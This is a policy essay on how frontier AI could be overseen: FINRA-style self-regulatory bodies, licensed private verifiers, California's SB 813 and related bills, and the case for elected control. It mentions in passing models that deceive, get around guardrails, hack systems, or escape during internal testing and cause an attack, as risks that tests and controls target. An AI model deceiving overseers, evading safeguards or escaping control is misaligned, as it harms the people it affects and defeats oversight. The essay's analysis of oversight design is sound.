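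Some of the precedents Google cites are weaker than others. It cites the American Medical Association, but doctors choose whether to join it, and state medical boards license them. It also cites the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the SEC appoints that board's members and can dismiss them. Being legally private evidently gives a body little independence if its supervisor picks its board.

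Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, put testing first in his July 2026 plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under the plan, a standards body would write the tests and work with federal agencies and national laboratories to run those that bear on national security. Developers would voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

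The tests would cover dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, deception, and attempts to get around safety guardrails. The body would update them about once a quarter. It would consult developers on the tests at first but later write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Industry would pay most of the costs. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough.

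Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had proved effective. Until someone makes that decision, a developer that skips its safety work does not risk being blocked, so the commitment problem remains. The companies under review would also have a reason to keep finding fault with the tests.

### What became of the Treasury plan

The Trump administration was working on something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, and AI companies disliked the government's improvised interventions. The plan would have let both industries help set the standards. When White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles reviewed it in July,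 its funding, tests and the SEC's exact role were unclear.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create an SRO, but it had stalled by late August, according to *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* (The Information) and *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). Some of the largest technology companies had objected. Trump telephoned Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in the week of 17 August. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that the body's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk all raised concerns with Trump and stalled the plan. In July,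 Musk had praised Hassabis's similar proposal.

Both models the White House was considering in early September were industry-run (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*), so these executives were not resisting a government takeover.

The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 without government oversight.

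The new authority would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has spelled out its enforcement powers. 李 reports that the authority's working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, and did not expect it to cover Meta or many open-source developers at first. An authority with no supervisor and no compulsory membership lacks most of what gives FINRA its power.

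A supervised SRO is still possible. In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, six companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text acknowledges that lawmakers may later turn its steps into law (Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has experience supervising FINRA. He may let industry leaders set up an SRO, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). His task force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do (LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy*, 2026), so its recommendations are due in early February 2027.

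As of early December 2026, it appears that Trump has not signed the stalled order and the three developers have not launched their authority. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and plans to spend more time on policy. On 4 December he backed principles that King Charles III presented to AI executives in London. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) says the principles are not meant to shape a regulatory system.

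### A more detailed design

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, before Google did. His later design settles many questions that Google, Hassabis and Bessent left open.

The first is who decides which companies must join. Thomas, like Google, would start with a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, but he would have the supervisor adjust it and eventually replace it with a capability test. If existing members controlled the threshold, they might set it low to burden small rivals with costs, or high to keep those rivals from voting on the rules. Google would let the FARO or a federal standards agency write the new threshold. Hassabis would give the task to his standards body.

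Thomas rejects the SEC as the supervisor because it lacks the expertise and secure facilities to test models for cyber or biological threats. He would split CAISI and build the supervisor within the Commerce Department around CAISI's testing staff. He accepts that Commerce tends to favour industry but thinks a supervisor anywhere in government will now follow the party in power.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly, since giving each firm a seat would make it easier for one company to push rules that hurt its rivals. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto a candidate but would not have to confirm one.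 Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Congress would have to name the first independent governors itself or set up a committee to choose them.

Thomas expects an SRO to write one adequate set of rules and then stop unless pushed to continue. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. Two existing supervisors each have part of this power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard but cannot penalize it for a poor one, while the SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules. Developers would presumably prefer their own draft to the supervisor's, so they would have a reason to meet the deadline.

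Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even for use only within the company. The SRO would also audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. It could order extra testing or closer monitoring for a violation, while the supervisor would handle large fines and the suspension of released models. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO. These officers would form an industry-wide committee and could take warnings directly to the SRO's board. An officer who could lose a licence for signing off on a bad test would have a personal reason to refuse, and could take the licence to another employer.

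To fund all this, Thomas proposes a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a percentage of spending on computing. His benchmark for a good engineer's pay is about $1 million a year. If spending on computing came to $100 billion a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a levy of 0.3% would pay for 300 such engineers. The levy would also cover foreign and open-source models run on American computers.

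The full design needs legislation. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust lawsuits. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that follow the agreement's standards.

### Why supporters want a private board

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas argues that this makes the SRO's private board the best remaining protection against sudden political change, because the president could not dismiss its members.

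The president would still control the supervisor, which would have a lot of power. Courts do not allow a private body to make binding rules without government approval, so a supervisor that wanted weak standards could refuse to approve strong ones. It would also approve the SRO's budget and hear appeals, so if a valuable model failed its tests, the developer could ask the president's appointee to overturn the result.

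A private board would still make such a waiver harder, because the supervisor would have to overturn the result in a formal appeal, with the SRO's evidence on the record. Thomas would also require the supervisor to give reasons for its own rules and any changes to the SRO's rules, to seek public comment when it requested a rule, and to defend disputed decisions in court. The board's insulation therefore helps more to keep an existing standard in force than to get a new one past a reluctant government.

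The argument from pay is more practical. Thomas admits that Congress could give a government agency higher salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but says it has never combined them in a direct regulator. Congress came closer than he allows with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale. But no American agency pays its engineers close to $1 million a year, and Thomas is probably right that Congress would not vote for such salaries.

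### The accounting-board alternative

The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis draws a different lesson from *Slaughter*. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues against having a supervising agency because the president can dismiss the head of any such agency. AI companies already have internal safety procedures. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. Gadinis thinks the companies still need a written standard from an independent board and auditors who check that each company has met it.

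Gadinis takes the idea from international accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write accounting standards. He calls it a club, and the SEC refused to recognise its rules until it changed. The International Accounting Standards Board replaced the committee in 2001. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a monitoring board of securities regulators has had to approve the foundation's trustees, who choose the standards board's members. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

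This arrangement separates the people who pay from those who write the rules more thoroughly than FINRA does, since no current accounting-firm employee can vote on a standard. It also gives regulators a say in appointments without letting them edit the rules. But it did not protect the board from political pressure. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments threatened to override the board's rules on how banks value their assets, and within days the board relaxed them without its usual public consultation.

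The accounting board also depends on governments to make its standards compulsory. Securities regulators can act against a company that ignores them, and the company can lose access to the stock market. An AI standards board would need the backing of an authority with similar power over AI releases, which in the United States would probably be a federal agency under the president. Officials would therefore still have to enforce the standard under Gadinis's design, even though they wouldn't write it.

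### Industry money and the drift of the board

The Council on Foreign Relations article's comparison with credit-rating agencies is only partly fair. A bond issuer that disliked its rating could hire another agency, but a developer could not leave a compulsory SRO. If Congress fixed the levy, a developer could not punish the SRO by withholding money either.

Google's FARO would bring the problem back, because developers would hire their own auditors in its first years. Experiments with auditors suggest that who hires them matters. Thomas avoids the problem by having the SRO's own staff do the audits, although he would also bring in developers' employees on temporary assignments to help draft the rules.

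The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that AI companies should not fund the safety specifications. Thomas's levy would not meet that condition, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power as well as developing AI. Thomas replies that spreading the cost across the whole computing market gives no single developer much influence. The legal limits on the levy probably protect the SRO more than the choice of who pays it does.

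Drift toward industry among the public governors is harder to prevent. On a board like FINRA's, with 12 public governors and 10 from industry, one public governor who starts voting with industry produces an 11–11 tie, and a second gives industry the majority. With a margin of three, Thomas's upper figure, the public side would keep its majority after one such change but lose it after two.

His method of choosing governors could add to the drift. Every independent candidate would need the approval of most of the industry governors, so five out of ten could block anyone they thought too strict. Thomas wants this because he thinks governors whom the companies respect will be more effective. But the companies could also use the veto to fill the independent seats with people who rarely challenge them. An accounting-style rule that gives public regulators the veto, and industry none, would be safer.

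Supporters also expect rivalry among developers to help, since each wants the SRO to examine its competitors. Rivalry offers less protection when all the members would gain from a weaker rule.

### Secret findings

The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. An AI regulator, however, could learn exactly how to make a model attack a power grid. It would also hold unreleased models from every leading developer, which would make it a major target for foreign spies. If intelligence agencies took control of the regulator to protect it, it could become a branch of those agencies without the usual legal safeguards. If the regulator avoided sensitive subjects, the United States might first learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary.

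Google's answer is to give FARO employees security clearances and keep the existing programmes for early government access to models. It would also keep every final audit report confidential to protect security findings and trade secrets. The security argument doesn't justify keeping every report confidential, because a finding that a company skipped its own review procedure need not reveal any security weakness. Google would also let companies fix problems before the auditor finished the report, so even the FARO might not learn how serious those problems had been.

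A regulator could publish which tests a model took, whether it passed and how certain the result was, but withhold details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then notice if one company's models kept receiving exceptions.

### Acceptance abroad

According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. Google hopes that other countries will sign agreements under which a model that passes the FARO's checks automatically passes theirs. Thomas also sees mutual recognition as the long-term answer, with each country testing its own companies' models.

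Until then, his design would bar American cloud companies from offering a foreign model unless the SRO had certified the version they planned to sell. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them, partly because foreign nationals cannot get the clearances that sensitive tests require. Thomas points out that foreign companies already list on American stock exchanges under rules they did not write. But those companies choose to enter the American market, whereas a European government that accepted an American certificate would be relying on it to protect people at home.

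Some governments and AI companies support common standards. In November 2026, Canada, France and four other countries joined ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in a declaration that commits them to common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US government, Google and Meta had not signed. Accounting offers more encouragement, since most of the world uses standards that a private board wrote. But that board first became independent of the accounting industry, and the regulators with a veto over its trustees came from several countries. None of the American AI plans gives a foreign government a similar role.

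According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the American public is also likely to distrust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear, while nobody examines AI's effects on jobs, privacy and inequality. Google would leave these subjects to other laws. That makes sense for a technical regulator, because experts on biological weapons have no special authority on unemployment. But this approach will satisfy the public only if legislators pass those laws.

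### Closer federal control

American finance has had private regulators for most of a century, and federal control over them has grown. In 1975 Congress required these self-regulatory organizations to get SEC approval for nearly all rule changes and allowed the SEC to rewrite their rules.

A scandal in the 1990s brought further changes. Stock prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz found in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) that, for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to police its members. The association agreed to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside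 the industry, which led to the public majority on FINRA's board.

In the latest change, the SEC (2026) proposed on 20 November 2026 to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, citing cost overruns and problems with its funding and governance. The SEC ordered this database of trading activity after the "flash crash" of 2010, and an organisation that FINRA oversees runs it. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* explains that the industry had fought for years over who should pay. The SEC would now pay its own share with money from Congress.

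The proposal would leave FINRA in place, but it is still relevant to the AI plans. Supporters of an SRO want industry money so that the regulator doesn't depend on Congress, but in this case disputes over that money helped bring back government involvement. An AI levy that Congress fixed in advance would leave less to dispute. A president who can dismiss the SEC's commissioners also gains influence over financial regulation each time the SEC takes over a task from a private body.

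Thomas would answer that a supervisor needs the power to step in when a self-regulatory organization fails. The dealers' association changed its board because the SEC could censure it, but the AI authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no such agency supervising it.

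## The case for licensed private verifiers

A self-regulatory organisation holds a monopoly, so if the companies it oversees capture it, every developer in the country answers to the same weak examiner. Government could instead license several independent verification organisations (IVOs) and let them compete to check developers. Supporters hope this would combine private-sector pay and speed with some protection against capture, but developers might simply hire the most lenient verifier.

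### From regulatory markets to a legal shield

The four-step design goes back to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Gillian Hadfield, an academic, also held a post at OpenAI at the time, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so both had ties to companies that such a scheme would cover.

1. Government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public's confidence in road safety.
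2. Private regulators apply for licences. Each has to show that its own methods achieve the outcome.
3. Companies must hire a licensed regulator, but they choose which one and can switch. The regulator writes rules for its clients, monitors them and penalises violations.
4. Government keeps measuring the results. It can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

A private regulator of self-driving cars might demand data from its clients' vehicles and use machine learning to spot risky driving. The government would compare accident rates among the regulators' clients and act against any regulator whose clients had too many crashes, without needing to understand the software.

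Government therefore keeps control of the goal, while the private regulators get operational independence. Hadfield and Clark care about this division because they think the usual alternative, private standards bodies, lets engineers make political choices. For example, one international standard on bias in AI offers statistical measures for a problem that courts treat as a legal question about discrimination. The public also can't easily check these standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

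*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme that rewards developers for joining by protecting them from tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer.

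A developer would lose this protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an attack by a model that escaped during internal testing. Ball suggests weaker versions too. The protection could stop at, say, $500 million of property damage, or a court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

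Ball thinks courts are a bad place to write AI safety standards because judges and juries with no expertise would set them one case at a time, and victims would tend to sue the richest company, which may not be the most culpable. He also compares AI to the telephone network, since people who lose money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a developer can train a model to refuse a scammer's request, while a phone company can't build its lines to block scams. Ball himself says developers should take primary responsibility for safeguards that include monitoring for illicit requests.

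The shield also makes a careless verifier more harmful, because victims would give up their right to sue and get very little safety in return. That could leave them worse off than if there were no scheme.

### Why supporters want several verifiers

Hadfield and Clark's main argument is that AI companies spend heavily on making models more capable, but outsiders have little to gain from inventing better ways to check them. They doubt that top engineers, even if governments could hire them, would have the incentives or support to invent much. A private verifier, by contrast, could win clients by finding a cheaper and equally reliable test. Ball expects verifiers to use AI themselves, for instance to write new tests or monitor developers automatically, so he would leave the choice of methods almost entirely to them.

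Several methods of regulation could also operate side by side. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three check whether the training data represents all demographic groups, three run statistical tests on the working system, and one asks jury-like panels to judge whether the system treats groups fairly. A country that distrusts the panels can license only the other six. A company can then choose a regulator licensed in every country where it wants to sell. Because each government keeps its own requirements, this arrangement might meet less resistance abroad than a single American standards body would.

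Having several verifiers could also help prevent capture. Each has a reason to report a competitor that wins clients by cheating, and the government gets several sources of information about the industry. The government also has fewer organizations to supervise. Hadfield and Clark give the example of 5 or 10 private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

This last advantage disappears at the frontier, because there are only about five developers. Hadfield and Clark warn that a market with two or three companies could hardly support competing regulators. Five is not much better, because if three verifiers shared five developers, at least one verifier would have no more than one client, and a verifier with a single client could not risk upsetting it. Verifiers could get more business from developers outside the frontier, but then the law would have to cover many companies whose models pose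 less danger.

Separate verifiers may also think alike. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers. Many of these people share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Three firms that hire from this pool could easily miss the same problem.

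Kalkar and colleagues also disagree with Ball about what a verifier should certify. Ball prefers that verifiers certify companies, because developers adjust their models almost weekly and a certificate for one model would soon be out of date. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the verifier tested. By Kalkar and colleagues' figures, leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a yearly audit would happen about once every six releases. An audit of the company could catch poor procedures that affect all six, but only a test of each new model can show whether it has acquired a dangerous ability.

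### What the laws provide

California's SB 813, written by state senator Jerry McNerney, lost much of this design as it went through the legislature. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names the bill's sponsor as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal. One early version followed that proposal closely, but the official summaries of successive drafts, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), show that legislators removed two of its provisions. Under the first, the state's Attorney General would have approved private bodies for three years at a time. Under the second, if one of those bodies had certified a model, a court hearing a claim for injury or property damage would have presumed that the model's developer took reasonable care.

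Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final act on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes California's Government Operations Agency responsible for designating IVOs and gives it until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria. An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the IVO. Before deciding on standards and criteria, the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

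Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and those that do get little in return. If someone later sues over harm from the model, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The state Senate approved the final text 37 to 0, a result that is much easier to get for a law that requires nothing of the companies.

The change of licensing authority also left the scheme less insulated from political pressure. Californians elect their Attorney General separately from the governor, but the governor appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency. The act requires the agency to write procedures for suspending IVOs that take into account any conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Such a broad ground can help the agency remove bad verifiers, but a governor who wanted to help a favoured company could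 also press the agency to use it against a strict verifier.

A companion act, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors more widely. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register of them by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of a company's compliance with state AI law. They pay an annual fee, and the agency can remove them from the register for misconduct and refer them to the Attorney General. Auditors may not take on a company if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it.

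Earlier drafts barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final summary contains neither ban, so it appears that an auditor could apply for a job at a company within days of auditing it.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first such law in the nation, although Connecticut had approved a small pilot in May. Kalkar and colleagues list these and other American laws and bills. Four of them show the main choices.

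| Law or bill | Who approves the verifiers | Who must use one | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | Evidence it can use in court |
| Connecticut's HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection, which can choose up to five | Nobody | Evidence it can use in court |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No named agency | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Compliance with a legal duty |
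| The federal FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Compliance with a legal duty |

Illinois requires large developers to undergo audits by competent auditors who are financially independent of frontier companies, but it does not license the auditors. California will license verifiers but does not require anyone to use them. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and require developers to use them. Verifiers would check every six months that a developer was reducing catastrophic risks, and CAISI would develop the standards for testing. Because the checks would be compulsory, Congress would not need to offer Ball's legal shield to attract developers.

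The Commerce Department, which answers to the president, would license verifiers and hold the bill's emergency power to suspend a model. A private verifier could still report that a model was dangerous against the White House's wishes, which a civil servant might be afraid to do. But the verifier would need the same administration to renew its licence.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections will help it get a hearing, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Even if all 56 Democrats voted for it, the bill would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto it.

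### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Developers already choose their own evaluators. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic picked the consultancy Accenture as a partner for evaluations inside the company. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness here as in the credit-rating business, where banks could shop around for a better rating.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds when a third agency, Fitch, began to take a larger share. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied how this affected the two older agencies' ratings. Fitch grew more in some industries than in others, so they could compare those ratings across industries and over time. Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies gave higher ratings. Those ratings were also worse at predicting defaults and less closely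 related to the interest rates that investors demanded.

Other researchers dispute that Fitch was the cause. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang argued that Fitch's share was higher in industries that differed in other ways, and that its growth had not inflated ratings once they allowed for those differences.

Competition has also raised standards in some cases. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips studied ratings of insurance companies in *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (2012). A.M. Best had a monopoly on these ratings until Standard & Poor's entered the market with stricter standards. The better insurers in each of A.M. Best's grades then paid for a second rating to show that they were above average for their grade. In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information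 Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014), Han Xia found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more accurate after an agency paid by investors began to cover that company.

So whether competition leads to leniency depends on who pays and whether anyone rewards a strict rating. The strong insurers wanted a tough examiner because their customers would notice. Ball expects AI developers to care about their reputation in the same way, since they want to sell to banks and other cautious businesses. But his legal shield gives the same protection whichever licensed body issues the certificate, so a developer that mainly wants the shield has a strong incentive to get it as cheaply as possible.

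Ball proposes to deter negligence through collective punishment. If the commission found that a private verifier had been negligent, it could revoke the verifier's licence, and all of the verifier's clients would lose their protection. Companies would therefore avoid a verifier with a reputation for carelessness, because they could lose their own protection after another client's disaster.

An invented example shows how strong this threat would have to be. Suppose a careless verifier saves each client $c$ a year in safety work. Each of its $n$ clients has a chance $h$ of causing a major harm in a given year, after which the commission always revokes the licence. If a client values its legal protection at $V$, it does better with a strict verifier, whose licence is safe, when

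$$V\left(1-(1-h)^n\right) > c.$$

With $c = 10$, $h = 1\%$ and a single client, the protection has to be worth more than 1,000. With five clients, the chance of losing it rises to about 4.9% a year, and the threshold falls to about 204. Crowding into a careless verifier becomes riskier, as Ball intends, but the protection still has to be worth about twenty times what the developer saves each year.

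The commission might also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence. If all five leading developers used the same verifier, revocation would expose them all to lawsuits at once, including four that had caused no harm. A government that gives way over one valuable model would find this even harder. If developers expected the commission to act only half the time, the protection would have to be worth about 408. Ball also leaves open whether developers would lose protection for harm that had already happened. If they lost it only for future harm, they could soon replace it by signing up with another licensed body.

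Hadfield and Clark would deal with leniency differently. In their scheme, verifiers compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence guarantees quality because government measures the outcomes. This could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count, but catastrophes are too rare. In the example above, a careless verifier with five clients would have a 78% chance of getting through its first five years without a major harm. Government would have to judge the quality of the verifier's tests instead, which would take some of the scarce experts the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

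Hadfield and Clark accept that weak supervision could ruin their plan. They point out that credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were deliberately protected by law from liability for their mistakes. A federal discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give IVOs similar protection. CAISI would license them, but nobody could sue them except for wilful misconduct. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which would remove another possible check on a careless verifier.

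### Taking the choice away from developers

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers keep paying for verification but stop choosing who does it. The law would require developers to pay fees in advance into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would then select, assign and pay the verifiers. The fees would vary with how much work a developer's models required, and neither developers nor verifiers would have a say in governing the fund.

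When a model needed checking, qualified verifiers would submit plans describing their methods and the evidence they wanted. The administrator would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several verifiers qualified, it could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to the choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not request a different verifier simply because it expected more lenient treatment.

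The administrator would pay the verifier as it completed agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The verifier also could not sell advice to the companies it assessed. This rule comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. An auditor that earns more from consulting than from auditing may not want to lose the consulting work over a bad report.

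A developer can also weaken a check by holding back information. Kalkar and colleagues would let the verifier report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding it. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original verifier could block them.

A separate oversight body would license verifiers for particular kinds of work. It would review a random sample of their assessments, the most important ones, and any that drew credible complaints. A verifier with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments and could lose its licence. This threat is more practical than Ball's because the body could act on a badly done test before anyone got hurt, and the verifier's other clients would lose nothing.

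Contributions to the fund would have to be compulsory. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a trust that started with $130 million. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. Verifiers in that position would have to worry about the next payment whenever they criticised a developer.

These changes would largely stop developers from shopping for lenient verifiers, but they would also remove most of the market that Hadfield and Clark wanted. Verifiers would compete to please the administrator, so a new testing method would spread only if the administrator recognised its value. Capture would also become easier, since anyone who controlled the administrator could steer the most sensitive work to the most lenient verifier. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body, which would house the administrator,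 could sit outside government to avoid political shifts and salary caps, but it would then need protection from the industry, as a self-regulatory organisation does.

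## The case against insulation

A commission with staggered terms, a private board and an administrator who assigns verifiers would each give power over AI models to people whom voters cannot remove. Some critics want elected politicians to keep that power. Others expect the industry to gain control of any regulator that specialises in AI, so they would rely on ordinary consumer, competition and liability law instead.

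### Why elected officials should decide

A regulator that blocks a frontier model may prevent an attack, but it may also delay new medicines or leave the armed forces with weaker tools than a rival's. People disagree about these trade-offs, and even setting the pass mark for a safety test may involve them. Supporters of elected control think that whoever makes the choice should answer to someone voters can remove. If a protected commission blocks a model and most of the country disagrees, an election can't change the decision until enough commissioners' terms run out.

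Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, made a well-known case for presidential control of agencies in *Presidential Administration* (2001). She argued that the public can follow a president's decisions more easily than an agency's, and that a president elected by the whole country has reason to look beyond the interest groups around each agency. She accepted that Congress could still make some agencies independent.

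Alexander Hamilton warned in *The Federalist* No. 70 (1788) that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Suppose a commission approves a model's release by three votes to two, and someone then uses the model to cause a disaster. The majority can blame the staff's tests, the staff can blame the standards, and the president can blame the commission.

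Insulation also protects bad judgement, because a fixed term helps a regulator who has misread the evidence as much as one who is resisting lobbyists. No elected official can order the Federal Reserve to change interest rates, and it kept its main rate near zero until March 2022, by which time consumer prices had risen by more than 7% in a year.

Waiting for new appointees to correct a regulator's mistakes would be harder in AI, where developers release new models quickly. If a commission had five members and one term ended each year, a new president who couldn't dismiss anyone would need about three years to replace a majority. At the pace Kalkar and colleagues give, a leading developer would release about 18 models in that time.

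Even people who favour independent agencies set conditions that AI may not meet. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, listed several in *Unelected Power* (2018). Legislators should delegate to an independent agency only when they can state a clear goal, the public's preferences about it are fairly stable, and governments would have trouble keeping their promises without delegating. The regulator's tools should also work reliably, and it should not have to make large choices about who gains and who loses.

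AI regulation meets Tucker's condition about promises but does badly on the one about reliable tools, because tests for dangerous capabilities are new and often imprecise. Nobody knows how stable public preferences about such a young technology will be. Tucker's conditions therefore make a much stronger case for delegating a narrow question, such as whether a model gives serious help in making a biological weapon, than for delegating the whole field.

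The other main argument concerns security crises. If a foreign government steals a model, or an American company's AI agents attack another country's network, someone has to decide whether to shut systems down, warn the public or prepare a military response. The president already directs the diplomats, intelligence agencies and armed forces. A commission that had to meet, vote and publish its reasons might act too late, or contradict what the president was telling the other government.

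### Trump's Accord and task force

President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. He has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). His approach keeps federal coordination close to the White House and leaves most of the checking to AI companies.

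The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, fits on one page. Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that the model does not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
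2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

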